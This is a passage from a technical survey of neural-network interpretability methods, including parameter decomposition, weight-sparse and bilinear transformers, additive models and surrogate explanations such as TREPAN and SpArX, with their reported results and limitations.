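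They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 947 examples produced the "o" with less disturbance to other text than the manual edit caused. One trained on ten examples caused less disturbance than the edit close to the emoticons, but more in text generally. Although training with enough data worked better, the edit still counts in favor of the description, because it did what the researchers had predicted without any training. They acknowledge, however, that they chose a case in which the model had a few subcomponents almost exclusively for emoticons.

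*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, instead trained selected subcomponents. Its results improved immediately when it limited training to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a harder test, targeted decomposition, which finds only the subcomponents that a model uses on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in a large remainder. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove the remainder, so the subcomponents must produce the model's output without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays on, but the method still penalises subcomponents that matter there. Without ordinary text, the subcomponents are arbitrary in directions that the chosen inputs never use. In a comparison, removing subcomponents found without ordinary text badly disrupted the model's output on other text.

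Python programmers usually abbreviate the libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey studied a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters on only two inputs, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for just one of the inputs. Removing the subcomponents specific to one input erased its completion, with almost no effect on the model's predictions for other text (a KL divergence below 0.01).

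They then selected two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer. Within each pair, they swapped the output directions u and left the input directions v unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in real code. On most other tokens the divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the model had predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

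This is the best evidence so far that subcomponents can correspond to real mechanisms. The optimisation did not reward the swap, and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs. However, the evidence involves two short memorised phrases, which they call a relatively easy target. Knowledge that a model uses in many contexts is probably spread over more subcomponents.

### Different runs and redundant mechanisms

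Targeted decomposition also lets researchers examine more closely whether the subcomponents are a property of the model or of the run that found them. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model for the numpy and pandas prompts from two random starts and found strong agreement between the matched results, especially in the input directions. They also compared a joint decomposition for both prompts with separate ones for each. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones.

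The full VPD decomposition is less reproducible. Between runs with different random starts, the average best match had a cosine similarity of 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions, where 1 means the same direction. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a 768-dimensional space usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, but 0.5 still corresponds to an angle of 60°. The average could mean that every subcomponent matches moderately well, or that some match almost perfectly and others not at all. Either way, a reader can't assume that a second run would have produced the same subcomponents. The number of subcomponents is stable, but two runs can find the same number without finding the same ones.

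Redundancy is one possible reason for such differences. In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), either input alone is enough to bring the output to 1. When both inputs are 1, VPD could mark the weight from x₁ as needed and the weight from x₂ as removable, or the reverse. Both options meet every requirement on that input, so the choice is arbitrary. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that some redundant mechanisms may be missing from a decomposition entirely. They consider the problem unsolved for full decompositions and possibly worse for targeted ones, where a missed mechanism can go unnoticed in the remainder.

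### Larger models

Targeted decomposition needs much less compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition to extract what the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. The resulting 1,638 subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original model on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but failed on other languages (a divergence of 2 or more). Their largest model is only about the size of GPT-2 small.

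Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied parameter decomposition to a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B, by changing the method's requirements. In activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), sparse features learned from the activations determine which subcomponents are active, with one feature for each subcomponent. The active subcomponents have to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole model's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. ASPD doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to the weights, or the inactive ones to be removable in any combination.

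Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one weight matrix in each of three models. They used the intruder test, in which guessing scores 0.2, and an editing test. For the editing test, they removed the subcomponents most relevant to a target feature and measured what share of the resulting change fell on that feature, relative to removing random ones:

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
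|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intruder test, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing, ASPD | 3.1× | 2.7× | 6.7× |
| Editing, VPD | 0.9× | 0.5× | 0.9× |

VPD's scores on the two larger models are no better than chance. Discarding importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, raises its score on GPT-2 small to 0.53 but barely helps on the larger models. These results cast doubt on their view that the approach is more or less ready for use at scale, but they aren't conclusive, because they come from single matrices and from researchers promoting a rival method.

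ASPD's editing results also look better as ratios than as absolute numbers. On Qwen-3-8B, only about 5% of the total change fell on the target feature, although that is a lot for one feature among tens of thousands.

Cao and colleagues dropped two requirements, that the subcomponents add up to the weights and that they be robust to random ablations, because adding them to a related method made most of its scores worse. On GPT-2 small, that method's intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.45 with the first requirement and to 0.18 with the second. But the intruder test measures whether subcomponents are easy to describe, and a lookup table could do well on it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation requirement probably has value and leave including it to future work.

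In VPD, the subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the model's weights. ASPD drops this demand. Its subcomponents only have to help reproduce the matrix's output on typical inputs, so they need not be parts of the matrix. Subtracting one from the weights, as in the editing test, might therefore add a new mechanism instead of removing an existing one. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, and ASPD is probably best understood as something between a decomposition of the weights and a substitute for them.

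The subcomponents can still be informative. Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small at once, using 442,368 subcomponents. They found some subcomponents that match known steps of the John-and-Mary circuit. Removing one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name.

### Global pieces, local interactions

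A list of subcomponents doesn't explain how they work together. In the princess example, Bushnaq and colleagues measured one subcomponent's influence on another by multiplying three quantities: the sensitivity of the second's activation to the first's, the first's activation, and the first's causal importance. They say these measurements are only local, because the values depend on the prompt and a saturated softmax can make a strong influence look weak. Also, no one can calculate the model's output from the resulting diagram without running the model. For these reasons, they describe their explanations as incomplete.

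The subcomponents are the same for every text, and some of their roles recur. The explanation for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence at the same positions. The six subcomponents that the simple method found for the prince also produce "his" when given the princess sentence, which suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default. This hypothesis can be tested on other sentences, but the strengths of the connections would have to be measured again for each one.

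It is also hard to state when a subcomponent matters. VPD uses the second neural network to predict this. The published dimensions of this network imply roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This network takes the model's activations for the whole text as input, including those for later tokens. Researchers summarise its predictions in labels such as "predicts emoticons", but found that some labels missed part of what a subcomponent does. VPD would also have trouble separating mechanisms in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position, because it relies on differences in when they are needed.

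In attention, the strengths of query and key pairs come almost entirely from the weights, so they apply to every text. The softmax still makes each pair's effect depend on the other pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues do not yet have an equivalent description for MLP layers, where subcomponents interact through a non-linearity. Their preliminary measurements suggest that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, perhaps because subcomponents that interacted heavily would be hard to remove independently.

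## Networks trained so that their weights can be read

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for readable pieces inside a finished network. They can also change the training or the architecture so that the raw weights are readable from the start. Such a network needs no decomposition to explain it, but it may cost more to train or be less capable.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

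In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers to predict Python code while holding most of their weights at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. After every training step, they keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep starts at 100% and usually falls to its final level over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to be kept.

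Each neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few channels, which are the coordinates of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels. It also gives each channel a meaning of its own, because the rotations that leave a dense model's output unchanged would make zero weights nonzero in this one.

Gao and colleagues also gave the model a dense table with one score for each pair of tokens, which raises or lowers the logits depending on the latest token. The table is easy to read because it mostly records which tokens tend to follow which, and the sparse weights then don't need to store this information.

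Even a sparse model has too many weights to read at once, so Gao and colleagues studied it one task at a time. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they gave every node in the model an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. They then optimised the switches, with the weights fixed, to keep the task loss low using as few nodes as possible. Nodes switched off stay at their average activation over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuit consists of the nodes left on and the non-zero weights between them.

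### One circuit in full

In one task, the model must close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the last token, where the model predicts the next one.

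Suppose, for example, that the opening quotation mark gets an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0 each. The softmax then gives the opening mark a 0.94 share of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for all other tokens, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

This explanation is close to what someone reading the weights would want, since it lists every connection in the circuit and its sign. But it covers only one task, and the circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that the two neurons and the head's key and value channels have to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also found that some but not all of the circuit's nodes keep exactly the same meaning on ordinary code.

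A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer list, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10.

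The complete model makes the predicted mistake even when none of its nodes are switched off, and so do dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. These tests are the best evidence in the study, because reading the circuit led to correct predictions about the complete model on new inputs.

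Gao and colleagues interpreted three simple-looking circuits by hand, and each took about a day. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

To compare sparse and dense models fairly, Gao and colleagues chose two with about the same loss on ordinary code and pruned both in the same way. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so those nodes are necessary for the task.

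Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making it wider, while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, gives both smaller circuits and a lower loss. Larger models can therefore recover some of the lost capability, but the compute they need grows quickly. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Much of this is because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, which scattered non-zero weights don't form. On Nvidia's H100, these block operations run about 16 times as fast as any others.

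Gao and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. One way around these limits is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

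### Does pruning find the model's own circuits?

Jacob Drori repeated the study in February 2026 with models trained on short stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Many of the circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they did not describe what the models were doing.

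One test of pruning used a task in which the model continues a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The right answers were changed to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, a nonsensical rule that the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" answer with a probability above 95%. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit that performs a task well is clearly not evidence that the model contains a mechanism for that task.

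Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned circuits and the complete model. In one pruned circuit, a node was negative for female names and close to zero otherwise. In the complete model, the same node was positive for male names. In another circuit, a node at the last token showed whether the first person in the sentence was male or female, but in the complete model its value there didn't depend on that person. Pruning had also removed an attention pattern. The complete model's head attends to the name, while the pruned head attends to all tokens equally. This still works because the pruned head's remaining value channels respond only to names.

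The most direct test used new inputs. Drori used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun, "him" or "her", refers to the first person. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could use the gender of the first name or the opposite of the gender of the second. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender, and the complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. They used the second method, although the complete model must have been using a better one.

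Normalisation is one reason pruning can succeed in this way. Switching off most nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the last normalisation layer amplifies whatever remains. A few nodes that each contribute slightly to the right answer can then produce it confidently. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation can't be the whole problem.

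Drori criticizes the pruning method, not sparse training. His criticism also doesn't fully apply to the original circuits, because he set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages. He did this to get smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, in which removed nodes take values from other random inputs. Letting an adversary control the removed nodes, as in parameter decomposition, would be stricter still.

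This criticism applies less to the bracket circuit than to the sixteenfold difference in size. Predictions based on the circuit held in the complete model, where pruning could not have helped. The size comparison depends entirely on pruning, and nobody has shown that it would hold for circuits that also pass a good test of faithfulness.

### Testing one weight at a time

Researchers can also study sparse models without pruning them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one short description that holds across all the text a model normally sees. They tested samples of non-zero MLP weights from four models: a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse model and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

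One study set each weight to zero in turn and used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed at every position in a text. It then gave the most affected positions, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs. Each program takes a position in a text and returns true or false. For example, one returns true if the token is "import" or "from".

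To score a program, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program returned true, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where true − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The inverse score uses the same formula as the recovery score but keeps the weight only where the program returns false. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. In an invented example, the normal loss is 2.3400, and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. Keeping the weight only where the program returns true gives a loss of 2.3401, so the recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where the program returns false gives 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The overall score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. The pass mark is 0.75.

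A program that is always true would have perfect recovery but explain nothing, so programs may be true for at most half of all positions. A random program that is true for half of them would score about 0.5.

With 100 attempts per weight, some programs will pass by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the best program on text that the language model had not seen. For the strictest figure, they used ten new samples of text and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high:

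| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Published summaries of this work give higher numbers. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the rates for one new sample, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The abstract of the full paper gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The rates for ten samples are the safest to use because chance affects them least.

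The two story models are the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description. The rates depend on which language model writes the programs. In a less strict version of the test, they varied by up to about 30 percentage points across four language models, but the networks ranked in the same order with all four.

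Descriptions of individual weights can be more precise than descriptions of whole neurons. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Some of these matter only for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model seems to detect verbs of speaking, such as "said" and "whispered". Its individual weights show that some inputs also suppress it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed".

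The test probably misses some weights that have a clear role. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the programs could use only the current token, since a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When the programs could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the weight scored 0.83. Programs of this kind also can't express properties such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

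Still, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have explanations, but this is true only if the zeros are counted, and they make up about 98–99% of the weights. Zeros are easy to explain, but a reader has to understand the non-zero weights to know how the model works.

A passing program also shows only when a weight matters. Someone who knows that a weight matters after "import" can predict where the model will get worse if the weight is removed, but not which words the weight makes more likely or which other weights it works with. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim state this limitation. Their descriptions are global in that they cover the model's usual text, but they leave out what each weight computes.

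### Sparsity added after training

Removing weights from a trained network takes much less compute than training a sparse one, so it would be useful if it also made the network easier to explain. Zhang (2026) tested whether it does in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, using vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, retrained the networks to recover accuracy, and looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduces a network's decisions about one class.

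To account for Drori's findings, Zhang searched for circuits that matched the network's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and limited how much the normalisation layers could amplify the remaining nodes. Zhang also compared only circuits that reproduced their networks equally well.

In the original network, a circuit contained on average 15.0% of the network's 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. Circuits in the main pruned networks were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. They contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups, so the network would have seemed simpler by a measure based only on the weights. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned circuits could also look smaller than the originals.

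Zhang argues that training with few weights lets a network organise its computation around them, while pruning only deletes parts of a computation that dense training has already organised. This fits the results so far, but Zhang didn't train a sparse vision transformer to test it. The tasks also differ, and recognising an alligator in a photograph probably takes more nodes than choosing a quotation mark, however the network is trained.

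Another option is to limit the number of active neurons and leave the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer on children's stories, allowing only the eight most active neurons in each layer to respond to any token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to new passages. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

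This constraint also adds less overhead than sparse weights do. In these models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. The neurons are much easier to describe, but their weights are still dense, so describing a neuron doesn't make its connections readable. Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits with a median of 12 neurons, but each circuit accounts for a single prediction. They tested these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's objections to pruning apply here too.

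### Layers that only multiply

In a ReLU layer, a weight's effect depends on which units are on. Bilinear layers avoid this by having no units that switch on or off. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers of the form

g(x) = (W·x) ⊙ (V·x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A further matrix then combines the results into the layer's output. Many current language models use almost the same layer, but pass one of the two vectors through a non-linear function first.

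Every output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. For any output direction, the weights of these products form a symmetric matrix Q, which can be split into eigenvectors:

xᵀ·Q·x = Σᵢ λᵢ·(vᵢᵀ·x)²

Each eigenvector vᵢ is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue λᵢ determines how strongly the pattern raises or lowers the output. The patterns contribute separately, so a reader can study them one at a time. Multiplying a row of W by some number and dividing the matching row of V by it leaves Q unchanged, so this description doesn't depend on that arbitrary choice of scale.

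XOR needs only one bilinear unit. If both rows of weights are (1, −1), the output is (x₁ − x₂)², which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs. Its matrix is

Q = [1, −1; −1, 1]

with one non-zero eigenvalue, 2, whose eigenvector is proportional to (1, −1). The two entries of −1 off the diagonal add up to −2, which is the size of the interaction in XOR. In the ReLU version, the interaction also depended on a bias, but here a reader can take it directly from the matrix, and it holds for every input.

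Pearce and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. Each digit has up to 512 eigenvectors, but keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. The most important eigenvectors look like parts of digits. For the digit 5, two of them detect the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions. Networks trained from different random starts had very similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, whereas the average similarity between subcomponents from different runs of VPD was about 0.5.

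They also used the weights to find flaws in the network. Without noise in the training images, some eigenvectors depended on pixels at the edge of the picture, where there is rarely any ink. They used these eigenvectors to construct faint patterns that made the network misread digits, and did so without running the network or using any images.

In a six-layer language model, they found a small circuit that handles negation. When earlier features favour negative words such as "bad" and the current token is "not", an output feature promotes positive words such as "good". Neither input has much effect alone. In the matrix Q, the entries for the combination are large, while those for each input with itself are negligible. An approximation with two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, and 0.76 at large activations. They say they picked this example because it was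 clear.

A bilinear design reduces capability only slightly. When trained on the same amount of data, a bilinear language model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the usual design. When trained for the same time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted a model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing the non-linear function during further training, which raised its loss by about 0.05.

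Bilinear layers are therefore much more practical than sparse weights, but they explain less. The full set of eigenvectors reproduces one layer exactly. But two stacked layers produce products of four inputs, and twelve can produce products of 4,096, so nobody can write out a deep model this way. The softmax in attention and the normalisation layers remain. In deep models, Pearce and colleagues also had to use features learned from activations to choose the output directions, so their analysis depended on a dataset. They warn that an eigenvector may still mix several concepts, partly because eigenvectors have to be at right angles to each other even when the concepts are not.

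### One curve per input

Additive models go further and allow no interactions between inputs at all. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives the general form:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), each function f is a small neural network that receives one input. Its weights may be as hard to read as any other network's, but readers don't need them, because a plot of a one-input function shows everything it does over the plotted range. The curves and the constant β₀ are the complete model, so a reader can predict any output by reading one value from each curve and adding them to β₀.

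This gives a faithful global explanation whenever an additive model is accurate enough, and the paper reports little loss of accuracy on tabular data. But an additive model can't compute XOR, because the interaction between its inputs is always zero and XOR requires an interaction of −2. The curves are also informative only when each input is meaningful by itself, as a person's age is and one pixel of a photograph usually isn't.

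As in linear models, correlated inputs can leave the explanation undetermined, so two equally accurate models may have different curves. In practice the differences may be small. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compared four ways of fitting additive models on a benchmark and found that most produced very similar curves, although those from the least accurate method were noticeably different.

*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) relaxes the ban on interactions by letting an input's effect vary with its context, with a penalty controlling how much. On simulated data without interactions, both this model and an ordinary additive model recovered the true curves. When the penalty is weak, however, a single curve no longer shows what an input does.

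### Patterns as the only learned weights

*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) presents a network whose learned weights are themselves the explanation. The network detects students who "game" a maths tutoring program, for example by guessing or by asking for hints until the program gives the answer. Its input is a sequence of five actions, each described by yes-or-no properties such as "asked for help" or "gave a similar answer".

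The network has one layer of filters, each covering three actions in a row. Penalties during training push every weight in a filter towards 0 or 1 and discourage impossible combinations, such as an action that is both a request for help and an attempt at an answer. A weight of 1 means the action must have the corresponding property, and a weight of 0 means the property doesn't matter.

The next layer has no learned weights. It divides the number of required properties present by the number required, and counts a match only if the result is almost exactly 1. For a filter that requires four properties, an input with all four scores 1 and matches, while an input with only three of them scores 0.75 and doesn't match. The network flags a student if any filter matches. Its complete mechanism is therefore a list of patterns, which anyone can use to predict its output for any sequence by hand.

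The constraints made learning stall repeatedly, so Pinto and Paquette restarted parts of the network 50 times and collected the useful filters from every round. They removed duplicates and filters that a more general one already covered, which left 210, and kept the best 132.

On new data, the network's agreement with human labels was 0.319 by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), compared with 0.330 for an earlier set of 13 patterns written with the help of a human expert. The network learned none of the expert's patterns, and its own were more complicated, averaging 12.0 required properties against 4.9 for expert patterns of the same length. About two thirds of the student sequences it flagged were false alarms, but the explanation is still faithful to the network in those cases.

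Pinto and Paquette call the network fully interpretable, meaning that its explanations are also understandable, but they had not yet tested this on people. The 132 patterns contain roughly 1,600 conditions in total. A teacher could easily check the one pattern that flagged a particular student, but might struggle to say what all the patterns have in common. The method also needs input properties that already make sense to people, which here came from earlier interviews with an expert.

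## Explaining a network through a simpler substitute model

Pinto and Paquette's network is readable because they designed it to be. To explain a network that already exists, researchers can run it on many inputs, fit a simpler model to its outputs, and read the simpler model's parameters. This substitute gives an output for every input, so it offers a global explanation, but the explanation may not be true of the network.

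### Decision trees

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches an answer. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that fits such a tree to a network. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data further down the tree because each branch receives only some of the training examples. TREPAN can make more examples by drawing a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data. Each new example must satisfy the tests higher up the branch, and the network provides its answer. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing a test. A test can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which helps keep the tree small.

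TREPAN extends the tree first at the node with the highest value of

reach · (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at a node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04, so it comes before a node that 5% of inputs reach, with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. The tree can have at most 15 tests.

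Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy and fidelity on new examples, and compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
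| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The trees are also small, with 9 to 12 tests on average. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5 needed 155.

A substitute model can agree with a network on most examples and still differ on the ones a user most wants to understand. In the promoter task, the answer is yes or no, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of examples, and the network is right 3.0 percentage points more often, so the tree must be right on about 5.7% of examples where the network is wrong. Since the network is wrong on only 9.4% of examples, the tree fails to reproduce about 60% of its mistakes and would be a poor tool for finding out why the network makes them. In the heart disease task, by the same calculation, the tree fails to reproduce only about 10% of the network's mistakes.

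### Additive curves

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used additive models as substitutes. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units, then chose one curve hᵢ for each input to minimise the average of

(F(x) − h₀ − h₁(x₁) − … − hₚ(xₚ))²

where F(x) is the network's score. Training a model on another model's outputs in this way is called distillation.

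To check that the distilled curves describe the network and not just the data, Tan and colleagues trained networks on a function that was a known sum of curves. A large network learned it with a typical error of 0.14, and a network with only eight hidden units had an error of 0.48. The curves distilled from the large network nearly matched the true ones, while those from the small network captured only their rough shape. They also used the curves to pick inputs on which the large network should do worse than usual, and its error on those inputs was 0.17, compared with its typical 0.14.

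They then added interactions to the function, with every input varying independently between −1 and 1. The term x₁·x₂ left the curve for x₂ unchanged because x₁ averages to zero. The term |x₃|^(2|x₄|) added its average over x₃, 1/(2|x₄| + 1), to the curve for x₄. An additive curve therefore includes only the part of an interaction that remains after averaging over the other inputs, so a reader can't see the rest.

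The results on real data varied widely. The table compares the networks with additive models distilled from them, using typical error (lower is better) or AUC, a measure of ranking on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Dataset | Measure | Network | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | Error | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Loan scores | Error | 1.91 | 2.35 |
| Telescope signals | AUC | 94.1 | 90.8 |
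| Pneumonia | AUC | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Credit risk | AUC | 79.4 | 79.4 |

The bike-rental network probably relies on combinations of inputs, such as the hour and the day of the week. Its additive substitute missed the network's predictions by 0.92, more than twice the network's error in predicting rentals.

A later version of the study, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* by Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023), found that substitutes with interactions, such as trees, tended to be more accurate, but that machine-learning practitioners were better at using the additive curves.

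Correlated inputs can make these curves misleading, as they can linear weights. Tan and colleagues doubled the recorded bike rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18, retrained the network and distilled it again. The curve for temperature gained a bump, as expected, but so did the curve for "feeling" temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. The network may have used both inputs, or the additive model may have split the effect between them.

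### Same answers for different reasons

A substitute can predict a model's outputs well while using different inputs, and mistaking its inputs for the model's can have serious consequences. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a substitute could use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

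In *SpArX*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) likewise argue that a substitute can match a network's outputs without matching its mechanics. They therefore build the substitute from the network's own hidden units. SpArX groups units in the same layer that have similar activations across a dataset, then merges each group into one unit. It averages the group's biases and incoming weights. It sums the outgoing weights, because the merged unit has to replace the combined effect of all the members.

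Their example is an XOR network with four hidden units. Two of them are active only for the input (0, 1), with activations of 1.7 and 1.8, and the other two only for (1, 0), with activations of 2.3 and 1.5. Merging each pair leaves two units, one for each input that should give 1. The merged units don't exactly reproduce the originals. If the outgoing weights of the second pair were 0.5 and 0.1, for instance, the original units would contribute 2.3·0.5 + 1.5·0.1 = 1.30 to the output, while the merged unit would contribute 1.9·0.6 = 1.14.

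SpArX then presents the smaller network as a graph of arguments. Each unit is an argument, a positive weight means one argument supports another, and a negative weight means one attacks another. In the XOR example, each input supports one hidden argument and attacks the other, and both hidden arguments support the output. Ayoobi and colleagues prove that an argument's final strength equals the corresponding unit's activation, so this step loses nothing and any unfaithfulness comes from the merging.

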